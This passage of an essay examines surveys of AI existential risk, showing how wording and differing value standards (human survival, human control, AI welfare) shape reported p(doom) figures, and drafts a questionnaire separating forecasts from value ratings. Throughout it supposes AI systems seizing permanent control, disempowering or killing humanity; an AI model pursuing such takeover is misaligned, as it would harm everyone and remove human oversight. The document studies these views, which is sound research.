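For the main question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

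The words "on humanity" largely determine whose welfare counts. If Daniel answered, he would have to count human extinction as extremely bad even if happy AIs followed, because the question is about humans and gives extinction as its example. His answer would be closer to Ruth's figure than to his own, unless he treated the AIs as part of humanity, as Ord's definition might allow.

The question leaves respondents to decide how to classify a comfortable life under permanent AI rule, so three people who think that outcome equally likely could classify it differently. Omar, who holds the human-control standard, might call it extremely bad. Ruth might put it under "on balance good", and someone who expects AIs to govern much better than politicians might call it extremely good.

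Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction:

- the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome
- the chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years

The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The shares of respondents who gave at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41%.

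All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the results don't show how likely respondents thought each one was. Benthall's question about "similarly bad outcomes" also applies to the word "similarly" here. Omar would include many more kinds of disempowerment than Ruth would.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question should produce lower answers than the first, but it produced slightly higher ones. Different people answered each question, so chance may explain some of the gap. Wording may explain the rest, because a specific story can make an outcome easier to imagine. Differences in values are unlikely to explain it, since both questions describe the bad outcome in the same words and the organisers assigned the questions at random.

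Grace and colleagues observe that the answers about extinction were close to those for "extremely bad". They think this might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or severe disempowerment. That may be right, but similar totals can include different outcomes. In the previous section, Ruth and Daniel both reported 25%, although they agreed on only 15 of those percentage points.

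Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 38% gave an "extremely bad" outcome that much. Some respondents may think that permanent disempowerment could be less than extremely bad. A more mundane explanation is that people who must divide 100% among five outcomes give each one a lower probability than they would if asked about it alone.

Individual answers would be better evidence than these totals. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, and the anonymised data are public, so researchers can compare each person's answers. Someone who gave 20% to extinction or disempowerment but only 5% to "extremely bad" may not think every outcome in that 20% would be extremely bad. They may also have answered carelessly, which a researcher could not rule out without asking.

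Wording can also change answers to questions that don't involve values. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to questions about either tasks or occupations. The combined forecast from the 1,714 answers about tasks was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047. For machines doing every occupation, the combined forecast from 774 answers didn't reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, these are nearly the same event. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. A gap between two surveys therefore doesn't show that their respondents held different values, or even different forecasts.

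The results are also old. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. As of March 2026, AI Impacts had still not published a 2024 survey. The 5% median is best read as what researchers thought in October 2023.

### Counting deaths instead of judging outcomes

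Some surveys define outcomes with numbers instead of words such as "bad". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

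| Median estimate by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | About 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes, and the experts in those rows include specialists in nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. A headline that gives a 6% risk of extinction "according to experts" is therefore not about AI alone. The experts in the last two rows specialise in AI. Their figure for catastrophe is four times their figure for extinction, although none of them changed their forecasts.

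The threshold of 5,000 is close to Ruth's standard but not identical to it. If AIs kept 10,000 people in a reserve, humans would not be extinct by either definition. If AIs left 4,000 people alive in one prosperous town, humans would be extinct by the tournament's definition but not by Ruth's. How the AIs lived would make no difference under either definition.

AI specialists in the tournament gave extinction about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. The tournament defined extinction, so as long as participants read the definition, the gap came from differences in their forecasts rather than disagreement about what extinction means.

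*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found an even larger gap. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to find out why. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million.

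The organisers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's loss of potential, but struggled to find criteria for judging whether it had happened. Their replacement is much easier to check, but it excludes many outcomes that worry people. One reader pointed out that a permanent totalitarian state probably wouldn't bring economic collapse or a tiny population, so Omar could think such outcomes very likely and still have to give a low probability.

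The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, which gives no strong reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100. No forecasting record could show whose values should define a catastrophe.

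### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the organisers again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers for a scenario in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

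| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both columns are conditional, so someone who quotes the 10% without "if progress is rapid" claims more than the experts did. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

A lower threshold produces a much higher estimate. The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. In a separate study of 272 experts in late 2025, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if business continued as usual. Readers need to know how many deaths each definition of "catastrophe"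 requires before comparing two figures.

The 10% threshold is closest to the existing-people standard, but that standard is met when most people die or end up badly off. A disaster that killed one person in nine would therefore count for the panel but not under the standard, unless it also left most survivors badly off. The panel would also exclude permanent misery that killed nobody, which the standard includes.

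The definition can also give strange results. If everyone chose to stop having children, the last generation would eventually be so old that more than 10% of them would die within five years. The definition would count those deaths as a catastrophe if AI had led people to make that choice.

The panel for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also placed AI on a ten-level scale of social impact, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave an 11% chance of AI reaching level 10 by 2040. Level 10 could include both a golden age and the end of humanity, so the 11% is not a risk figure, although readers could easily mistake it for one.

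The organisers also asked whether AI would be good or bad for the United States over the next 20 years. About 58% of experts expected a positive impact, compared with 42% of the public. But 68% of experts also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so many of them must think that other benefits outweigh this loss. Members of the public who expect the same loss might weigh it differently, and an answer of "positive" doesn't show how much weight a respondent gave it.

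In a later wave on benefits, panelists considered human health, lifespan, wealth and happiness, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These measures cover more of what matters to people than a death count does, but they leave out whether people stay in control and how any conscious AIs live.

Survey organisers can also misreport answers. In 2025, the panel's organisers asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average prediction was 23%, and the first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the predicted share of the panel choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress.

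For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 30% chance. She might expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her average prediction for the vote would be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5%, while the single most likely result would be 5%. Neither number equals the 30% chance she gives rapid progress. The organisers later corrected the wording of their report.

### A main worry is not a probability

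*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London that asked for no probabilities. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

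Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term, speculative risks. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and for not letting them describe risks in their own terms.

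The open question shows what researchers think of first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think any outcome is. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. All the researchers in the AI Impacts survey could have given extinction 5% and still named something else as their main worry, so the 3.4% and the 5% don't contradict each other. The 3.4% also doesn't mean that the other 96.6% dismiss existential risk, because each person could name only one concern.

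How the team sorted the answers also matters. Their category for existential risk covers "catastrophic or irreversible harm", and its sample answer mentions both a takeover by rogue AI and human extinction. A second category, at 1.0%, covers disempowerment, meaning the loss of human agency or meaning due to automation. A third, at 4.0%, covers alignment and control. Ruth's worry would fall into the first category, but Omar's could fall into any of the three. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may be in more than one.

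Researchers' forecasts also seem to influence their worries. About 5% of researchers who considered human-level AI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. This suggests that many in the second group were unconcerned because they doubted human-level AI would arrive, and that they would not necessarily welcome being replaced by it.

The next table matches each survey's best-known figure to the value standard it fits most closely.

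| Who answered | Figure | Closest standard | What a reader still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | Human-control | What each person counted as disempowerment |
| AI Impacts researchers, 2023 | 5% for "extremely bad" | None exactly | Which outcomes besides extinction people included |
| Tournament, 2022 | 3% or 0.38% for extinction from AI | Human-survival | Whether a few thousand people might survive |
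| Adversarial collaboration | 20% or 0.12% | Human-survival | How likely people are to live well but lose control |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 2% or 10% by 2100 | Existing-people | Whether most people die, and how survivors live |
| University College London, 2024 | 3.4% | None | How likely respondents think any outcome is |

No figure in the table fits the impartial-welfare standard, because none of these surveys combined the chance of losing humanity with the question of how the AIs would live. To use any of the probabilities, Daniel would have to add his own forecast of that.

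### How often the experts disagree about values

If experts argue mainly about what will happen, unclear value standards may distort most comparisons only a little. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this on a large scale with a paper first posted in December 2025. They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. The analysis had four main steps:

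1. Extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated.
2. Pair every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest.
3. In the pairs that contradict each other, find the premises that clash and label each clash as a matter of fact, forecast, cause, definition or value.
4. Keep only the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests resolved all the others.

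The analysis produced 7,526 contradictory pairs. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts and 11.1% about values. Values made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises, about 16.6% of which were value claims. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

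This fits the adversarial collaboration, in which estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160 under a shared definition. Different forecasts and beliefs about causes probably account for most of the disagreement between people who think the danger is tiny and people who think it is large.

The 11.1% is a share of clashing premises, not of the gap between people's risk percentages. Working out how much of that gap comes from values would need a calculation like Kitagawa's. One clash over whether flourishing AIs are a good outcome could halve a person's risk figure, while ten over technical details might barely change it.

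The method also only compares optimists with pessimists. Ruth and Daniel might both be pessimists, in which case the analysis would leave out their disagreement. Podcast guests are an unusual group, who may think human extinction is obviously bad and never discuss whether a successor could make up for it.

Unstated values are another difficulty. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their value premises implicit, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. The language models inferred the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the models seem to have extracted the arguments well. But a model can only infer the values an argument needs. If LeCun says that AI will stay under control, his argument doesn't reveal what he would think of a world where people lost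 control of it.

Given the study's results, values are probably a minor reason why sceptics and pessimists disagree, but they could still be a major reason why two people who both expect AIs to take over report different risks. The comments from February 2026 come from people who expect AIs to take over.

### Low p(doom) and permanent disempowerment

An online dispute among people who follow AI safety centres on that second kind of disagreement. One writer argues that a low p(doom) can hide a very bleak forecast. In the writer's example, AIs leave humanity the solar system and take the roughly four billion galaxies that humanity could otherwise reach. Many people wouldn't call that doom, because humans would survive. The writer counts it as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would lose nearly all of its potential. A person could therefore consistently report a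 20% chance of doom and a 90% to 98% chance of existential catastrophe.

Critics reply that people judge the future against what they have now. They argue that nobody owns those galaxies, so failing to get them is nothing like the violent death of everyone alive. They add that in ordinary English an "existential" threat is a threat to existence. The writer answers that no other known civilisation could claim the galaxies, so AIs would be taking something humans had a real prospect of getting. The two sides are using different baselines, and the choice of baseline is not a fact about AI.

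Another critic considers the example far-fetched, since AIs that took the universe would probably not respect humanity's borders, and concludes that a definition needn't cover it. The writer reasonably replies that people with different forecasts need to use the word in the same way to find out where their forecasts differ.

A more serious objection is that Bostrom's definition can include AIs, so a future in which they did something wonderful with the galaxies might not count as a loss. One participant in the dispute thinks AIs would probably look after the galaxies better than people would, and so worries about doom but not existential risk. This person has thought about disempowerment and chosen to leave it out of p(doom), but someone who had never thought about it could report the same number.

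Even people who use the stricter term disagree about how much has to be lost. The organiser of the first 2021 survey said that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would clearly be an existential catastrophe. A participant in the later dispute usually counts only losses of more than 99.999%. The organiser would therefore see a future that kept half of the galaxies as a catastrophe, while the participant would see it as a great success.

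Some of this may come from how much people care about the distant future. One participant suggests that the early researchers cared about it unusually strongly, and that AI company employees and the wider public, who joined the discussion later, use p(doom) for nearer dangers. That is plausible, but nobody in the dispute offers data on it, and none of the surveys above included a question about how much respondents care about the distant future.

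## Writing survey questions that separate forecasts from values

Questions about "extremely bad" outcomes mix forecasts with value judgments, but a survey can separate the two by asking in two stages. First, respondents assign probabilities totaling 100% to outcomes described in neutral terms. Then they rate how bad each outcome would be.

### A draft questionnaire

The first stage starts with definitions. "Human" means a living member of *Homo sapiens*. "AI system" means a machine built from scratch, not a copy of a human mind. Respondents then divide 100% among the answers to each question:

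1. Deaths: What is the largest share of humanity that AI systems will kill within any five years before 2200, on purpose or as a side effect? (Less than 10% / 10% to 50% / more than 50%, but not everyone / everyone)
2. Survival: Suppose AI systems do not kill everyone. Will any humans be alive in 2200? (Yes / no, because people stopped having children / no, for another reason)
3. Living conditions: Suppose humans are alive in 2200. Will most of them have a home, 2,000 calories of food a day and the freedom to move elsewhere? (Yes / no)
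4. Power: Suppose humans are alive in 2200. Who will make the final decisions about laws, weapons and energy? (Humans, who can overrule any AI system / AI systems, which no human can overrule / neither side can overrule the other)
5. Consent: Suppose AI systems make those decisions, or people have stopped having children. Did most of the world's adults vote for this beforehand in a secret ballot? (Yes / no)
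6. Successors: Suppose no humans are alive in 2200. Who or what will make the final decisions? (AI systems / uploaded copies of human minds / descendants of humans who altered their own biology / nobody)
7. Experience: Suppose AI systems make the final decisions. Will they have experiences? (No / yes, and they will spend more time in states they try to prolong than in states they try to end / yes, and they will spend more time in states they try to end)

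Software then multiplies the answers along each branch. If someone gives a 20% chance that AI systems kill everyone, and a 50% chance that those systems would have experiences they mostly try to prolong, the combined probability is 10%. Respondents should answer the question about AI experiences separately for futures with and without humans, because AIs that kill everyone may differ from AIs that don't.

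A ballot is a crude test of consent because AIs might manipulate the voters, but people with opposite values can agree on whether one took place. The question about experience could borrow two rules from the *Futures with Digital Minds* survey of experts: a computer system counts only if it is capable of subjective experience and its capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The threshold avoids arguments about vast numbers of barely conscious machines. It also leaves out machines that might matter for reasons other than experience, so respondents who care about those reasons should be able to say so.

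In the second stage, respondents rate outcomes on a scale of losses with two fixed points. Zero means that humans live as they do today and can overrule every AI system. One hundred means that AI systems kill everyone and have no experiences themselves. Respondents can go below 0 for anything better than the first and above 100 for anything worse than the second. They rate six outcomes, and assume that each one lasts:

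- Agreed AI rule: Humans live as they do today, but AI systems make the final decisions and no human can overrule them. Most adults voted for this.
- Imposed AI rule: The same, but there was no vote.
- Confined humans: AI systems keep all humans in camps, where people spend most of their time in states they try to end.
- Killing, then AIs that prolong their states: AI systems kill everyone. Afterwards they spend more time in states they try to prolong than in states they try to end.
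- Killing, then AIs that try to end their states: The same, but the AIs spend more time in states they try to end.
- Chosen ending: Everyone decides not to have children and the last human dies of old age. AI systems carry on, mostly in states they try to prolong.

The instructions must specify whose point of view to take. Respondents could first rate the list "by your own values, counting everything you think matters", then again "counting only what happens to people alive today". Someone like Ruth, who cares about the survival of the species, should rate the chosen ending much worse the first time. Finally, respondents say whether they would call each outcome a catastrophe. Their yes-or-no answers supply the 1s and 0s for a risk figure.

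The two fixed points work only for respondents who think the second is worse than the first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in the US and China in which 66% to 70% of people thought human extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 7% to 9% thought it would be good, and 21% to 27% said neither. A survey that uses these fixed points should therefore ask respondents which one they prefer before asking for any ratings, and report those who prefer the second, or have no preference, as a separate group. Leaving them out would overstate how much the public agrees.

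### Four invented respondents

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev fill in the questionnaire and give all their probability to four outcomes. Two of these are the fixed points, so they only need to rate the other two.

| | Human rule | Imposed AI rule | Killing, then AIs that prolong their states | Killing, then AIs without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
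| Ben's forecast | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Carla's forecast | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Dev's forecast | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Ana's rating | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Ben's rating | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Carla's rating | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Dev's rating | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Ana's expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. Ben's is 12, Carla's is 18 and Dev's is 23. These look like mild differences between people who broadly agree.

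Because the survey collected forecasts and ratings separately, an analyst can combine each person's forecast with everybody else's ratings:

| | Ana's ratings | Ben's ratings | Carla's ratings | Dev's ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | **20** | 12 | 36 | 20 | 22 |
| Ben's forecast | 36 | **12** | 56 | 28 | 33 |
| Carla's forecast | 10 | 6 | **18** | 10 | 11 |
| Dev's forecast | 21 | 13 | 44 | **23** | 25 |
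| Average | 22 | 11 | 39 | 20 | |

Numbers in the same column differ only because of forecasts, and numbers in the same row differ only because of values. The averages on the right range from 11 to 33 and those along the bottom from 11 to 39, so the four disagree a lot about both. This disagreement doesn't show in their own figures, in bold, because Ben has the most pessimistic forecast and the most lenient values, while Carla has the most optimistic forecast and the strictest values. Kitagawa's formula splits the six-point gap between Ben and Carla into a forecast part of 22 points and a value part of 28 points in the opposite direction.

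Proof that the AIs could not have experiences would raise Ben's expected loss from 12 to 42 but leave Carla's at 18.

### How wording changes judgments of extinction

People's ratings depend heavily on what a description mentions. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked these in the expected order, from no deaths to extinction, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

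Choosing the second difference means judging that the last 20% of deaths matter more than the first 80%, and so finding extinction uniquely bad. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference. Schubert and colleagues randomly gave people one of five versions of the question, and the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|
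| Original wording | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survives | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long future, far better than today | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the original wording were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and forget about the long term unless something reminds them. This is a good reason to ask about deaths and survival separately, because a question that combines them will mostly measure reactions to the deaths.

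The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking. About a third of the Oxford students who saw the original wording did so, and some of them may not consider extinction the worst outcome. The experiments also include no successors to humanity. In the version with the wonderful future, extinction means that all human knowledge and culture disappear forever, which would not be true if AIs kept them. Adding a fourth outcome, in which AIs kill everyone and then live happily, would test Daniel's view directly.

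Coleman and colleagues found that most people picture extinction as a catastrophe with great suffering, and consider it worse if it is painful. Respondents split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. If a survey question specifies only that "humans go extinct", respondents will therefore rate several different events.

### Whether people would accept replacement

The most relevant polls ask about rule by AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. About 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

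Teslo takes the results as a rejection of AI "gone right", because the questions described futures that AI companies hope for. But respondents may not have believed that those futures would go right. Someone who expects AI rulers to turn cruel has good reason to reject them, whether or not she would accept kind ones. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also attacks the pollster's motives, calling an earlier Blue Rose report on AI a messaging document for the Democratic Party. That criticism doesn't discredit the newer poll, but it makes the exact wording of the questions more important.

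The results suggest that many Americans share Omar's concern for human control. They don't show how many would accept AIs replacing humanity, or whether anyone would change their mind if those AIs were happy. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 67.9% of respondents agreed that we must not cause unnecessary suffering to a language model that becomes able to suffer. A person can agree with that and still think no amount of AI happiness would make up for losing humanity.

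An older survey, Tegmark's (2017) *Superintelligence survey*, came closer to the question by asking website visitors who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of 12 futures they preferred. In one of these futures, which Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* calls "Descendants", AIs gracefully replace humans. The 14,866 respondents chose to take part, so they can't be assumed to represent the public. The futures also had names such as "Egalitarian Utopia" and "Benevolent Dictator", according to Conn's (2017) summary, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Such names can bias respondents before they read the descriptions.

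Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI researchers would accept AI replacing humanity, so the evidence is only anecdotal. Vox quoted one researcher who would not mind if no humans survived. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a big AI laboratory who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but was better than everyone dying. He was accepting a loss of power that he considered inevitable, not welcoming replacement. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, found such views common there.

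An online poll asked effective altruists to pick the mildest of 11 scenarios that they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to rising inequality in a richer world. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. That is striking in a community that often uses Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe, but 21 volunteers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

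The poll also relied on everyone putting the scenarios in the same order. It listed a disaster after which AI takes control as worse than the same disaster without a loss of control. If respondents think AIs would govern better than people, they would reverse those two and could not answer with a single point on the line. Asking respondents to rate each scenario separately avoids this problem.

### Choosing the order, wording and number of questions

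Earlier questions can change later answers, so the order of the two stages matters. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing probabilities against consequences reduced the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%.

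Neither experiment varied whether respondents gave forecasts or ratings first. Asking for forecasts first seems better, since rating several terrible outcomes might make them feel more likely. But someone who has just given AI rule a 40% chance may rate it more favourably to avoid feeling hopeless. Organisers can ask half the respondents for forecasts first and the other half for ratings first, then publish the difference.

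The wording of a question may also affect forecasts. In one study by Coleman and colleagues, people gave a median 5% chance of extinction in the next 100 years when the question named no causes. The 12% above came from a group whose question mentioned nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics. The studies took place a year apart with different people, so the list of causes may not explain the gap. Randomly assigning the two wordings within one survey would show whether it does.

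Agree-or-disagree statements are even riskier. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 47.9% of respondents agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. That is hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 5% for extinction from all causes combined, unless many people agree with such statements without having a probability in mind.

The word "concern" should not appear in either stage, because it mixes likelihood with badness. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Some of them may think the threat is likely, and others may think it is unlikely but too terrible to ignore. YouGov asked about both concern and likelihood in a 2023 poll and found that young and old Americans differed more in their concern about human extinction than in how likely they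 thought it was.

Survey designers often use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that every respondent rates, to find out how people use a scale. If one patient rates an imaginary patient's pain a 3 and another rates it a 6, a researcher can use the difference to adjust the ratings the two patients give their own pain. This works only if both see the imaginary pain as equally bad. In the second stage, people may rate a vignette differently because their values differ, and adjusting for that would remove the differences the survey is trying to measure.

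Vignettes are safer in the first stage, where researchers can use them to test what respondents think the words mean. For example, a vignette might read, "AI systems set all taxes. Every four years, people vote on whether to switch them off. Who makes the final decisions?" A respondent who answers "AI systems" is using a broader definition of AI rule than the questionnaire's, and will probably give AI rule too high a probability.

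The seven forecasting questions have over a hundred possible combinations of answers, too many for anyone to rate, so the first stage splits the future into two, three or four parts at a time, and the second asks about only six outcomes. One reader of the poll about doom counted 25 question marks and said that a proper answer would take many hours. A pilot could test whether six outcomes are still too many, for example by asking people to rate one outcome twice and checking whether the ratings match. Splitting also distorts the forecasts, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the options in front of them. Giving some respondents a simple list of outcomes instead would show how large that effect is.

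### Whether experts' values should count for more

Experts may know more than the public about what AI will do, but it is much less clear that they know more about what would be good. Schubert and colleagues also tested people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the original wording and gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the public.

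Specialists may find extinction uniquely bad because they have thought harder about it. In the public samples from Britain and the US, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold this view, and so were people whom the survey reminded of the long-term future. But specialists may also have chosen their work because they already held this view. If so, giving their values extra weight would count the same opinion twice, once in deciding who becomes a specialist and again in the survey.

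Everyone would also live with the outcome or die from it, which is a strong reason to count each person's ratings equally. A sensible compromise is to combine experts' forecasts with the public's ratings, after giving the public the arguments and time to think. The table for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev makes this easy, because any forecast can be combined with any set of ratings. Organisers should still publish the experts' ratings, so that readers can see how much the results depend on whose ratings are used.

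### What a forecasting platform can settle

On a forecasting platform, people predict events and receive money or points if they are right. Each question needs a resolution rule, which states what evidence will decide the answer. "Will the United Nations estimate that fewer than seven billion people are alive in 2100?" has a clear rule. Rules for questions about power are harder to write, but judges could check whether a court or parliament had overruled an AI system. Whether an AI has experiences is a question that contains no value judgment, but no rule can settle it yet because there is no agreed test.

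Judges can't settle whether a successor was worth having, for the same reason that they can't score a forecast of "desirable future development". Participants in the online debate in *Discussion Thread* ran into this problem when they voted on whether preventing "our" extinction mattered more than improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as covering all intelligent life from Earth. One voter saw that, under this definition, AIs could kill every human without causing extinction, and ignored the footnote. An organiser considered a new rule that would count morally valuable digital minds as survival, but not AIs without consciousness or moral value. Another participant objected that people might never agree about which AIs belonged in which group, and asked what would happen if one small part of an AI system had a little moral value.

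A question about human extinction has a clear resolution rule, but no one could collect on a bet that it will happen. If humans have a 20% chance of dying out by 2100, a contract that pays $100 in that case should in theory be worth about $20, ignoring interest. In practice it is worth nothing to its owner. Scoring forecasters with points has the same problem. A forecaster who wants the best score should always predict survival, because if she is wrong, no one will be alive to read the score. Prices and forecasts on such questions will therefore tend to be too low.

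Bets on extinction can be paid in advance. An optimist gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity is still alive at the deadline. With a 20% chance of extinction, a fair repayment would be $125, since 80% of $125 is $100. Over several decades, however, interest and the risk of default would affect the repayment much more than the chance of extinction would. Questions about disasters that leave survivors, such as the death of 10% of humanity, don't need advance payment, but they concern a different outcome.

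### How the answers can mislead

The most serious danger is that people rate what they think will happen instead of what would be good. A commenter on the poll about doom declined to treat survival under AI rule as a separate case, arguing that people without power end up dead. The poll's organiser replied that the question was about what counts as doom, not probability. If Ana reasoned like the commenter and thought imposed AI rule had a 50% chance of ending in everyone's death, she might rate it 55 instead of 10. Her expected loss would rise from 20 to 29, and an analyst would wrongly attribute those nine points to her values.

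This mistake makes pessimists' ratings too high and makes disagreement about values look larger than it is. Telling people to assume that each outcome lasts should help. Someone who considers an outcome impossible may make the opposite mistake and give it a low rating because they don't think it's worth worrying about.

People may also give socially acceptable answers. Few would want to tell an interviewer that human extinction might be fine, so a survey of the public will probably understate support for replacement and make losses look too high. Among people who admire successionism, social pressure could have the opposite effect.

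Asking people how many statements on a list they agree with, rather than which ones, can protect their privacy. Half the respondents see four harmless statements. The other half see the same four plus "It would be acceptable for AIs to replace humanity". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 20% accept the extra one, and no respondent has had to say so directly. The method needs large samples, because small differences between the groups can arise by chance.

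A survey question that doesn't specify what kind of successors would replace humanity can bias ratings in either direction. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to replace our species reject AI successionism, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. If the questionnaire said only "successors", those people might rate replacement as a gain while thinking of their own uploaded minds, and the survey would overstate support for separate AIs. Respondents who imagined unfeeling robots would lead the survey to understate that support.

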